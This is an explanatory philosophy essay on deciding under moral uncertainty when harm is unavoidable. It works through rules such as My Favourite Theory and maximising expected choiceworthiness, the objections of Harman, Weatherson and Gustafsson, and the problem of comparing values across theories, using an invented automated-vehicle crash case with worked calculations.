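# Deciding under moral uncertainty when harm cannot be avoided, and whether the rule can be audited

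## What is an unavoidable-harm choice, and what is moral uncertainty?

An unavoidable-harm choice is one in which every available option harms someone or puts someone at serious risk. A hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice, as does a driver whose brakes fail on a crowded street. The person choosing may also be unsure which ethical theory is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. For example, the driver may not know whether only the number of deaths matters or whether it is worse to endanger someone who was safe. Philosophers have proposed and criticized a number of rules for acting under moral uncertainty since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

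A human driver in an emergency has a fraction of a second and mostly just reacts, but engineers designing an automated vehicle have months. Their design will determine, intentionally or not, who bears the danger. If they build in a rule, it makes sense to ask exactly how it is worded and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

Philosophers usually study unavoidable harm on the road through trolley cases, named after a thought experiment about a runaway trolley. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines these as cases in which the vehicle has two possible actions, the consequences of each are certain, and neither satisfies the interests of everyone affected. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, similarly described a dilemma as a case in which a vehicle must carry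 out one of two evils. In its example, a car can either head towards children playing on a hillside road or go over the cliff with its driver. People disagree about how often vehicles will meet such cases. A real emergency would probably offer more than two options, each with only some chance of death, but it would still be an unavoidable-harm choice.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about ethics

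The standard example of doubt about facts is Frank Jackson's story of a doctor, Jill. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, she has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

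Jill is uncertain about a fact, not about ethics. The standard approach in decision theory is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death -100, drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (-100) = 0, and drug A has an expected utility of 90. So Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the one drug that is certain not to be the best. Choosing whatever is most likely to be best is a poor rule when the possible mistakes differ so much in size.

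Someone can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what morality requires. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything relevant about restaurants, nets and malaria, she may not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

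MacAskill and colleagues think most people should be in Alice's position about many moral questions, because ethics is hard and equally intelligent, well-read people disagree about it. People are also generally overconfident. Psychologists have found that subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the figure comes from questions whose answers can be looked up, and moral beliefs can't be checked that way. MacAskill and colleagues admit this, but reply that a bias present in almost every other domain is probably present in ethics too, which seems fair.

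### Theories, credences and rules

Debates about unavoidable harm draw mostly on three families of ethical theory. Consequentialist theories judge an act by its consequences, so fewer deaths are better, other things being equal.

Duty-based, or deontological, theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also uses, is killing an innocent person. Keeling uses two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot to illustrate the contrast. In one, a trolley driver can steer away from five workmen and kill one instead. In the other, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept the steering and reject the surgery, even though both result in one death instead of five.

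Contractualist theories start from what people could justify to one another. T. M. Scanlon's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, is that an act is wrong if it breaks principles "that no one could reasonably reject". Contractualists therefore tend to compare people's complaints one at a time and resist adding many small complaints together to outweigh a large one. They disagree about whether to judge risky acts by each person's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view) or by what each person ends up suffering (the "ex post" view).

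Someone who is torn between moral theories can have a credence in each, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that anyone's credences are that precise, and they leave open whether the credences that matter are the ones a person has or the ones that person ought to have. They use "choiceworthiness" to mean how strongly a theory favours an option once all the theory's reasons are counted. A metanormative rule is a rule for deciding what to do given one's credences in several theories. The two best known are My Favourite Theory, under which one follows the theory in which one has most credence, and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), under which one handles moral doubt much as Jill handles her doubt about the drugs.

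### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

MEC multiplies and adds choiceworthiness values, and whether this is legitimate depends on what the numbers mean. Most people classify scales as the psychologist Stevens did in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. The classic example is the hardness of minerals. A mineral with a higher number is harder, but the size of the gap means nothing, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 50, 51 or any other numbers in the same order.

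On an interval scale, the gaps between values matter too, but the zero is a convention. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Centigrade are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two gaps are equal on either scale, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10, because 68 is not twice 50. An interval scale can be rewritten as x′ = ax + b, where a > 0.

A ratio scale has a true zero, as length does. Its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant, x′ = ax, so an object that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

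MacAskill and colleagues sort moral theories in the same way. On an ordinal theory there is a best option, a second best and so on, and nothing more. An interval-scale theory also settles how the gaps compare, for instance that A beats B by three times as much as B beats C. With a ratio scale it makes sense to call one option twice as bad as another. (There are also theories on which some options are simply incomparable, so that even the ranking has holes in it.)

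The distinction matters because arithmetic on ordinal numbers gives arbitrary answers. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two ordinal theories, one ranking X over Y over Z and the other ranking them in reverse. If each ranking is scored 3, 2, 1, all three options tie with an average of 2. But scores of 10, 2, 1 represent the first ranking equally well, and using them raises X's average to 5.5 while Y and Z stay at 2. X now wins, although neither theory has changed. Interval scales solve this problem within a theory, but they do not determine how a unit on one theory's scale compares with a unit on another's, which is a separate and serious difficulty.

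### The three-manoeuvre case

An automated vehicle carrying one passenger cannot stop in time. Its trajectory planner, the part of the software that generates possible paths and selects one, has three paths left:

- **Stay** keeps the vehicle in its lane, where each of two pedestrians faces a 0.5 risk of death.
- **Pavement** takes it off the road, where one bystander faces a 0.8 risk of death.
- **Wall** takes it into a wall, and the passenger faces a 0.6 risk of death.

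On each path everyone else is safe. The case is invented, but there is a similar one in German legal writing. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) considers a variant in which three pedestrians in the lane each face an x% risk of death or injury, and turning onto the pavement gives one pedestrian an 85% risk of injury and a 55% risk of death. If x were the risk of death alone, minimising expected deaths would mean turning once x passed about 18%, since three times 18 is roughly 55, while minimising the highest individual risk would mean staying in lane until x passed 55%. These two sensible-sounding aims therefore lead to opposite manoeuvres when x is between about 18% and 55%.

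The same thing happens in the three-manoeuvre case, with a third theory to complicate matters.

| | Stay | Pavement | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | two pedestrians | one bystander | the passenger |
| Risk of death for each | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected deaths | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Theory 1 (credence 0.40) | -10 | -8 | -6 |
| Theory 2 (credence 0.35) | 0 | -10 | -2 |
| Theory 3 (credence 0.25) | -5 | -8 | -6 |

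Theory 1 is consequentialist, and its aim is to minimise expected deaths. One option gives two pedestrians a 0.5 probability of death each, which makes 1.0 expected deaths. The other two options have 0.8 and 0.6. Each option's score is its expected deaths multiplied by -10, so the scores are -10, -8 and -6.

Theory 3 is contractualist and aims to minimise the highest risk that any one person bears. It does not add the two pedestrians' risks together, so Stay counts as 0.5 and scores -5, while Pavement and Wall keep their Theory 1 scores. The philosopher Derek Leben has defended a similar rule for automated vehicles. As Keeling describes it, the vehicle compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and takes the action with the highest minimum chance. The minimum chances here are 0.5 for Stay, 0.2 for Pavement and 0.4 for Wall, so Leben's rule also favours Stay. Theory 3 is an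 ex ante view. An ex post contractualist could object that a pedestrian who dies has lost as much as a bystander who dies, whatever the odds were beforehand.

Theory 2 is duty-based and penalizes an option for redirecting harm onto someone who was not already in danger. It uses this test because the distinction between killing and letting die would not quite work here. On Foot's account, the driver of a runaway trolley kills somebody whichever way it goes, and the stronger duty is to avoid killing the larger number. The driver of a car seems to be in the same position. Stay scores 0 because it redirects nothing. Pavement scores -10 because it moves the danger to a bystander who had nothing to do with it. Wall scores -2 because it moves the danger to the passenger, which is a milder offence since the passenger chose to travel in the vehicle that creates the danger.

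The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving offers some support for this pattern. It held that parties who generate mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It also refused to require a vehicle's user to give up their own life for others, which is a reason to count something against Wall. The fit is loose because pedestrians in the road are arguably non-involved as well, in which case the Commission's rule would count against Stay too.

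The three risks, the three credences, all of Theory 2's scores, and the factor of ten are stipulated. Only the scores on Theories 1 and 3 are calculated from the rest. The factor of ten does not matter within one theory, since rewriting Theory 1's scores of -10, -8, and -6 as 0, 1, and 2 would keep their order and equal spacing. It matters when scores are added across theories, because nothing so far shows that ten points on Theory 1 are worth ten points on Theory 2.

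The case involves uncertainty about facts, expressed in the risks, and uncertainty about ethics, expressed in the credences. Better sensors might make the risk estimates more precise, but they won't settle the credences. Wall ranks first on Theory 1, which has the most credence, while Stay ranks first on Theories 2 and 3, which have a combined credence of 0.60. Pavement is worse than Wall on all three theories, so the remaining conflict is between the pedestrians' safety and the passenger's.

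### What an outsider might check

Suppose the vehicle steers into the wall and the passenger dies. An accident investigator might begin by checking the maker's documents and the vehicle's design for a rule, written before the crash, about what the vehicle should do when every path endangers someone. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted guidance for programming vehicles to be made public and reviewed by an independent body. But there may be no such rule. Keeling accepts that engineers often build driving software "bottom-up", by training a neural network that contains no explicit rules.

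If a rule does exist, the investigator can check whether the machine follows it, but one crash is not enough to tell. If the rule is to minimise expected deaths, hitting the wall fits it, but also fits a cruder rule of steering away from anyone on foot. To tell the two apart, the investigator would have to change the case. If the passenger's risk were raised from 0.6 to 0.9, a vehicle that minimises expected deaths should steer onto the pavement, where expected deaths are 0.8, while a vehicle that only avoids people on foot would still hit the wall.

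The passenger's family may care more about whether the rule was morally right, which can't be determined from the documents or the tests. A maker could publish a rule of always protecting the passenger and build cars that obey it perfectly, and the rule might still be indefensible. The Commission doubted that anyone could program a choice between one human life and another in a way that was "ethically unquestionable". One can't always judge a rule by reading it, either. Keeling separates a decision procedure, the method a vehicle uses to choose an action, from a criterion of rightness, which is whatever makes the action right or wrong. "Brake hard and keep to the lane" doesn't mention deaths or duties, but a consequentialist might still defend it if vehicles that followed it killed fewer people over many thousands of emergencies than vehicles that tried to work out the best option each time.

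## Should doubt about ethics change what one does?

Philosophers who think doubt about ethics should change what one does usually start from cases in which ignoring the doubt looks reckless. In one from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor called Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would either let Anne survive with half the welfare she would have in full health or cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits the vial, both will survive with slightly less than half their full-health welfare. Susan is certain of these outcomes and that she should produce as much total welfare as possible. But she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as humans'.

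| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if only humans count | Total if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong, because it falls short of the best option on either view, by one point if only humans count and by two if both patients do. Giving the whole vial to either patient has a 0.5 chance of being right and a 0.5 chance of falling 50 points short. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split the drug, and it would be hard to argue otherwise.

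The "should" in Susan's conclusion seems to have a second sense, one that takes her doubts into account. It can't be the ordinary moral "should", because her conclusion would then contradict both of the views she takes seriously and she would have to give them up, which she doesn't. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if one should choose it in this second sense. They also imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought much harder about animals. On either view, paying is worse than giving the drug to the right patient without buying the letter, but $5 is obviously a good price for finding out which patient that is.

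Moral doubt can affect what someone should do even when nothing has to be traded off. Suppose Jane is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so choosing the foie gras would mean taking a moral risk with no benefit.

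MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people often can't tell moral doubt from factual doubt. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If only factual doubt mattered, she would have to work this out before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. People can sensibly assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but a person who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

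### The case for following the true morality

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects Uncertaintism, her name for the view that moral doubts should affect what people do. On her alternative, Actualism, what people should do usually depends on the true morality and on their beliefs about non-moral facts, and their moral beliefs are mostly irrelevant. She accepts that uncertainty about facts can call for caution. For example, a police officer who has promised to practise her shooting, but is only 90% sure that nobody is behind the targets, should not shoot. On Harman's view, this is because the officer might kill a cleaner, and her belief that killing cleaners is wrong adds no further reason.

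Harman's main example is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he gives 10% credence to the idea that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. He is 90% sure that he ought to keep his promise, but thinks that breaking it would be only a minor wrong. If the wrong he fears is grave enough, moral caution requires him to refuse. Harman thinks that Bob should teach her anyway, and that she could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew that he was only being careful.

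*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two cooks. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, not arsenic. Martha is deciding whether to have steak and, after studying the question, is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible. Both beliefs are true. Weatherson thinks Carla would be wrong to use the sweetener, because she would be risking people's lives, but Martha would do nothing wrong by eating the steak. He admits that this isn't very intuitive.

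He also argues that the simplest principle of moral caution undermines itself. Under this principle, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose someone is sure of the principle, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost sure that eating meat is permissible. She can deduce that eating meat is wrong for her, so she can't remain almost sure that it is permissible. Anyone who accepted the principle would need to be completely certain about meat one way or the other, which is absurd for such a hard question.

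This defeats the principle as stated, but only if "wrong" means the same thing both times. MacAskill and colleagues could answer that eating the meat is inappropriate given her doubts, which leaves open whether it is wrong. Weatherson knows that his opponents can repair the principle in ways like this, and declines to refute each repair.

For the three-manoeuvre case, his view and Harman's imply that the vehicle should hit the wall if Theory 1 is true and stay in its lane if Theory 2 or Theory 3 is. A maker that doesn't know which theory is true can't use this answer. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, calls such answers "singularly unhelpful". Weatherson accepts that people may not know the norms that apply to them. His position is consistent, but engineers must still decide what the software will do.

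### Fetishism, blame and regress

Weatherson explains the difference between Carla and Martha using an idea from the philosopher Michael Smith. According to Smith, good people care about particular things such as honesty, fairness and their children, and caring about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she doesn't have to if eating meat is permissible, so only a concern for morality as such could make her order the tofu.

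Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. A man who is unmoved by visual art has a small credence in a theory on which appreciating beauty is part of living well. Weatherson thinks the man makes no mistake by going straight home instead of stopping at a gallery. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the gallery would take up time he could spend on something he enjoys. They argue that if he had two equally long and tiring routes home, one of them past beautiful buildings, it would make sense to take that one just in case.

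They also argue that someone can care both about people and about acting rightly, and that anyone who cared about only one would be missing something. They point out that Weatherson himself allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might break the Golden Rule. If so, someone unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice could avoid a macho act in case it is a vice, which is already acting on moral doubt.

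This concession seriously weakens the fetishism objection. Engineers who care about both the pedestrians and the passenger can worry about how much it matters that steering into the wall moves the danger from the pedestrians to the passenger, without any special devotion to morality as such. Fetishism is also a fault in people's motives, and a rule for a vehicle might be good whatever the motives of the people who wrote it.

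Harman's own argument is about blame, and it is harder to answer. She holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively should not have done it, that is, should not have done it given their state of mind. If moral beliefs help to settle what people subjectively should do, then someone who is certain of a monstrous morality does what he subjectively should by acting on it, and so is blameless. Harman thinks this is false. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect the family's money. A woman who gives her husband poison, with every reason to think it will cure him, is blameless because she doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but Max has no such excuse because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

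MacAskill and colleagues agree that being certain does not by itself excuse anyone. They think Susan knowingly does something slightly wrong but has an excuse, because she considered all the evidence, tried her best and still couldn't tell which option was right. Harman, however, thinks people can reflect and listen to arguments as much as anyone could ask and still end up like Max, since ethics is hard. So MacAskill and colleagues' reply may justify excusing Susan without settling the dispute about Max.

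Sepielli has a better reply, though it gives up part of the view that Harman attacks. He makes what people subjectively should do depend on "epistemic" probabilities, not on how confident they are. Someone who says there is a slight chance of rain is talking about the weather, not herself, and she can be wrong. Similarly, a father like Bob might have a substantial credence that women shouldn't drive, but Sepielli thinks the probability of this is about zero, so moral caution gives Bob no reason to refuse his daughter. Somebody still has to judge the probabilities, and Sepielli admits that in saying zero he is expressing his own credences. On his account, a car maker couldn't defend the figures 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 just by showing that its directors believed them.

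Sepielli also questions whether every kind of "should" must match blame. He thinks that people who don't know what they have most reason to do can only try their best to do it, and that they therefore need a "should" that reflects their moral doubts. They can't try by following the true theory if they don't know which theory that is. He accepts that another sense of "should" depends on the true theory, but thinks nobody has to weigh the two against each other, because people who are sure of a theory will follow it and people who are unsure have no way to. If this is right, Harman could be correct about whom to blame and still have no advice for Susan. Philosophers still disagree about whether a sincere but false moral conviction excuses anyone, but the case for hedging doesn't depend on the answer.

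The regress objection is that people who doubt which moral theory is true can also doubt which rule to follow when in doubt about moral theories, then doubt how to handle that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that even if doubt is possible at any one level, it doesn't follow that anyone could doubt every level at once. A person can think through only three or four levels. They suggest that people go up only to the first level at which they have no doubts and follow the rule they find there.

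Sepielli thinks people can't guide their actions by a norm while they are consciously unsure of it, so he hopes that successive levels of rules will converge on one act. Suppose someone is slightly more confident in a theory that favours act A than in a theory that favours act B, but more is at stake on the second theory. They are unsure whether to follow the likelier theory and do A or weigh the stakes and do B, though they are much more confident in weighing the stakes. At the next level, they face the same choice between these two rules. Following the likelier rule leads to B. Weighing the stakes also leads to B if about as much is at stake on each rule, so they can then be sure of B without being sure of any rule.

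Sepielli admits that convergence becomes harder when people distinguish more options and more rules. In another essay, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts higher-level doubt among the most serious worries about the whole approach. This doubt is still a real problem, and it arises in the three-manoeuvre case as soon as one compares the leading rules.

### Three rules for one crash

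Under My Favourite Theory, the vehicle follows Theory 1 and hits the wall.

My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Stay has a 0.60 probability of being right, which is the combined credence of Theories 2 and 3, and Wall has a 0.40 probability, so under this rule the vehicle stays in its lane.

Under MEC, one multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the credences, and CW₁(A), CW₂(A) and so on are the choiceworthiness of option A on each theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

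EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A).

If the scores of the three theories are comparable, this gives:

- Stay: 0.40 × (-10) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × (-5) = -5.25
- Pavement: 0.40 × (-8) + 0.35 × (-10) + 0.25 × (-8) = -8.70
- Wall: 0.40 × (-6) + 0.35 × (-2) + 0.25 × (-6) = -4.60

Wall has the highest total. Moving from Stay to Wall gains four points on Theory 1 and loses two on Theory 2 and one on Theory 3. After weighting by credence, the gain is 1.60 and the losses add up to 0.95.

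So MEC and My Favourite Theory agree here, but for different reasons, and they could easily disagree. If the credences were 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, Theory 2 would be the favourite, so My Favourite Theory would switch to Stay. MEC would still select Wall, at -4.56 against -4.90.

The regress appears when the engineers go up a level and weigh the rules themselves, because they can still get conflicting answers. Suppose they have a credence of 0.45 in My Favourite Option, 0.40 in MEC and 0.15 in My Favourite Theory. If they follow the rule they find most plausible, the vehicle stays in its lane. If they choose the manoeuvre most likely to be correct given their doubts about the rules, the vehicle hits the wall, since MEC and My Favourite Theory both lead there and have a combined credence of 0.55.

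### Why stakes seem to matter

The main argument for MEC over its two rivals is that the size of a possible mistake should count as well as its probability. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, this person should choose A. But they would then run a 49% risk of doing something gravely wrong to avoid a 51% risk of doing something slightly wrong. Harman, in setting out the view she rejects, compares moral caution to buying fire insurance, which is reasonable even though homeowners don't expect a fire and lose money if none happens.

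Susan's case shows the same problem more clearly. She would never split the drug under My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option, because splitting it isn't best on any view she takes seriously. MEC favours splitting, which scores 73.5, while each of the other options scores 50. Her two views are unusually easy to compare because they agree on the value of Anne's welfare and differ only on Charlotte's. Theories 1, 2 and 3 have less in common, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare the stakes across such different theories at all.

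Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman are among those who doubt that stakes can be compared across moral theories, and their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory relies partly on that doubt. If such comparisons make no sense, nobody can fault the rule for ignoring stakes. They also argued that the rule protects people from "value pumps", which are series of choices that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off. My Favourite Option doesn't, because, like majority voting, it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

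Gustafsson and Torpman had to change the rule in two places. Someone evenly split between two theories has no favourite, and if he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. They therefore bar him from following whichever of the two he violated most recently. The second change covers cases like Jane's dinner, where her favourite theory permits every option. She should then consult her second favourite, and so on down the list.

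A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose the 0.40 credence in Theory 1 turns out to cover two theories with 0.20 each, one based on the number of deaths and the other on years of life lost. If everyone in the crash is about the same age, Wall is still the best option under both. But Theory 2, with 0.35, is now the favourite, so the vehicle stays in its lane, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything that matters to the crash.

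Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories should count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that this splits most people's credence into tiny pieces. They imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. She is unsure how much more, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions with 1% each, which disagree only in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she has to follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism oppose it.

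Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection needs one of two assumptions. Either people should do what is most likely to be right, which leads back to value pumps, or the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way of counting theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. The second half of this reply works only if someone finds that way of counting. Until then, a company writing a rule in advance could get whichever manoeuvre it wanted by deciding how finely to divide the theories it disliked.

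### Gustafsson's argument against his own rule

Gustafsson dismisses that objection, but he now thinks My Favourite Theory fails for another reason. In his argument, a person has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, X and Y. She knows that a newly published paper contains a strong new argument for one of them, but not which one. When she finds out, her credence in that theory will rise to 1/2 + e and her credence in the other will fall to 1/2 - e, where e is a positive number smaller than 1/4.

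She will then have to choose between two options, Up and Down. What Up is worth depends on the news.

| | Up on theory X | Up on theory Y | Down on either theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| News favours X | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| News favours Y | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the news favours X, X becomes her favourite theory. On X, Up is worth 5 and Down is worth 4, so under My Favourite Theory she chooses Up. If the news favours Y, she chooses Up for the same reason. Following the rule therefore means following a plan of choosing Up whatever happens.

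The next step is to work out how good this plan is if X is true. Before she hears the news, the probability that it will favour X is 1/2. But if X is true, the probability is higher, because good arguments are more likely to support a true theory than a false one. By the usual formula for conditional probability, it is

(1/2 + e) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 + e.

So if X is true, the expected value of always choosing Up is

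(1/2 + e) × 5 + (1/2 - e) × 1 = 3 + 4e.

The table is symmetrical, so the expected value is also 3 + 4e if Y is true. Always choosing Down is worth 4 on either theory, which is more than 3 + 4e because e is less than 1/4. For example, if the news would raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.6, always choosing Up is worth 3.4.

She can therefore be certain in advance that, whichever theory is true, her plan has a lower expected value than another plan she could have followed. Gustafsson thinks no adequate rule should lead to this, and he calls the principle that such a rule violates theory-conditional plan dominance. He calculates each expectation on the assumption that one particular theory is true, so his argument doesn't compare X's values with Y's. Someone who defends My Favourite Theory by doubting such comparisons can't use that doubt to answer this argument.

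The same problem affects My Favourite Option, since Up is most likely to be right after either piece of news. It also affects rules that rescale each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. If the news favours X, Up gets 1/2 + e and Down gets 1/2 - e. Gustafsson shows that rescaling by the spread of each theory's scores and Borda voting, which gives options points by their rank in each theory, fail in the same way.

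He thinks no rule of this kind could do better. Without comparisons between theories, one can say only that, after news favouring X, the slightly more credible theory supports Up and the slightly less credible one supports Down. It is hard to see how that could justify choosing Down. By symmetry, the same goes for the choice after news favouring Y, and together these choices make up the inferior plan.

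### Ways of resisting the argument

The news about ethics also changes what the options are worth, which may look suspicious. Gustafsson removes this feature in a longer version, where a separate random event determines the options. Up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and each theory is equally likely to be the one that gives it 7. Down is always worth 6. My Favourite Theory now leads her to choose Up only when her favourite theory gives it 7. This plan has an expected value of 5 + 3e on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing Down, so it is still worse as long as e is less than 1/3.

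Someone could also object to using conditional probabilities, and insist that the chance of the news favouring X is 1/2 whichever theory is true. This objection doesn't help My Favourite Theory, since always choosing Up would then be worth only 3 on each theory. Gustafsson also gives another case where judging plans in this way would rule out maximising expected value even when the theories are fully comparable, and he takes this as a reason to reject the method.

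A more promising solution is resolute choice, which means settling on a plan at the start and keeping to it even if it later looks worse than an alternative. At the start, neither theory supports always choosing Up. If X is true, the best plan is to choose Up after news favouring X and Down after news favouring Y, and if Y is true, the reverse plan is best. A resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would pick one of these two plans and so avoid the inferior plan of always choosing Up.

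Gustafsson has two objections to this. First, if she has picked the plan that is best on X and the new argument favours Y, she has to ignore that argument and choose Down, which is better only on X. Second, he sees no reason why a plan made at one particular moment should bind her afterwards. He makes the same objection to rescaling rules that take into account options she can no longer choose.

His second complaint has less force against a car maker, which chooses a plan at a particular moment, before the cars go on sale, and has good reasons to want them to behave predictably. His first complaint still applies, since makers can update their software and it would be strange to ignore a good moral argument because it was made after the release date.

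The argument also assumes that each theory measures value on an interval scale and that its supporters would judge a plan by its expected value. These assumptions suit most consequentialists, but they fit much less well with the view that certain acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. Gustafsson himself suggests treating X and Y as two forms of consequentialism. So he has shown that rules without comparisons between theories go wrong in some cases, but not that they do so for every combination of theories. A supporter of My Favourite Theory could accept this and use the rule only for the remaining cases, though a rule that fails in the simplest cases isn't very attractive for the difficult ones.

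MEC avoids the problem as long as the person keeps the same exchange rate between the theories. If one point on X is worth one point on Y, she chooses Down both times. If one point on Y is worth ten points on X, she chooses Down after news favouring X and Up after news favouring Y, which is the best plan if Y is true. When e is less than 1/4, no fixed rate leads her to choose Up both times. Gustafsson still suspects that any particular rate is arbitrary, but concludes that MEC may be the best rule available. The only alternative he mentions is that rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory, which he admits is little help to someone who isn't. The rate can also change the decision in the three-manoeuvre case. If each point on Theory 2 counted double, Wall would score -5.30 and Stay would still score -5.25, so the vehicle would stay in its lane and endanger the pedestrians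 instead of its passenger.

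## Can one theory's stakes be measured against another's?

MEC gives a verdict only once someone has decided how many points on one theory are worth a point on another. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018) illustrates it with a person who is evenly divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, and who can save several people by killing one. If she should weigh the stakes, saving some number of lives must be enough to justify the killing, but it is hard to imagine what could make that number seven instead of six or twelve.

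Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two reasons for doubting that such comparisons make sense. One, which he calls the Reference Problem, is that people who hold different theories may mean different things by "value". In the three-manoeuvre case, Theory 1's points measure expected deaths, while Theory 2's points measure how wrong it is to move danger onto someone. Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens adding such quantities to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

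Makins's second problem, the Scale Problem, arises even between theories that agree about what value is. On an interval scale, Theory 2's scores of 0, -10 and -2 could just as well be 0, -30 and -6, since Wall would still be a fifth as far below Stay as Pavement is. But the new numbers change the decision. Stay keeps its total of -5.25, while the other two totals fall:
- Pavement: 0.40 × (-8) + 0.35 × (-30) + 0.25 × (-8) = -15.70
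- Wall: 0.40 × (-6) + 0.35 × (-6) + 0.25 × (-6) = -6.00

The vehicle now stays in its lane. Multiplying Theory 2's scores by k makes Wall's total -3.90 - 0.70k and leaves Stay's at -5.25, so the choice changes from Wall to Stay when k passes 1.35 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.93. (Adding a constant to a theory's scores doesn't change the choice, because it moves every option's total by the same amount.) Engineers who want to use MEC therefore need to know whether k is above or below 1.93, and they can't find out by studying Theory 2.

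Philosophers who reject all such comparisons seem to go too far, since Susan can easily compare her two views about the chimpanzee. It is harder to explain what makes a comparison true, as MacAskill and colleagues try to do, and it is unclear whether any explanation will cover theories as different as Theories 1 and 2.

### Finding something the theories share

Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 looking for two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and using that difference as a common unit. To test whether the difference is the same, Sepielli once proposed that if two theories give the same ratios between the differences in value among some options, one may treat the differences themselves as equal.

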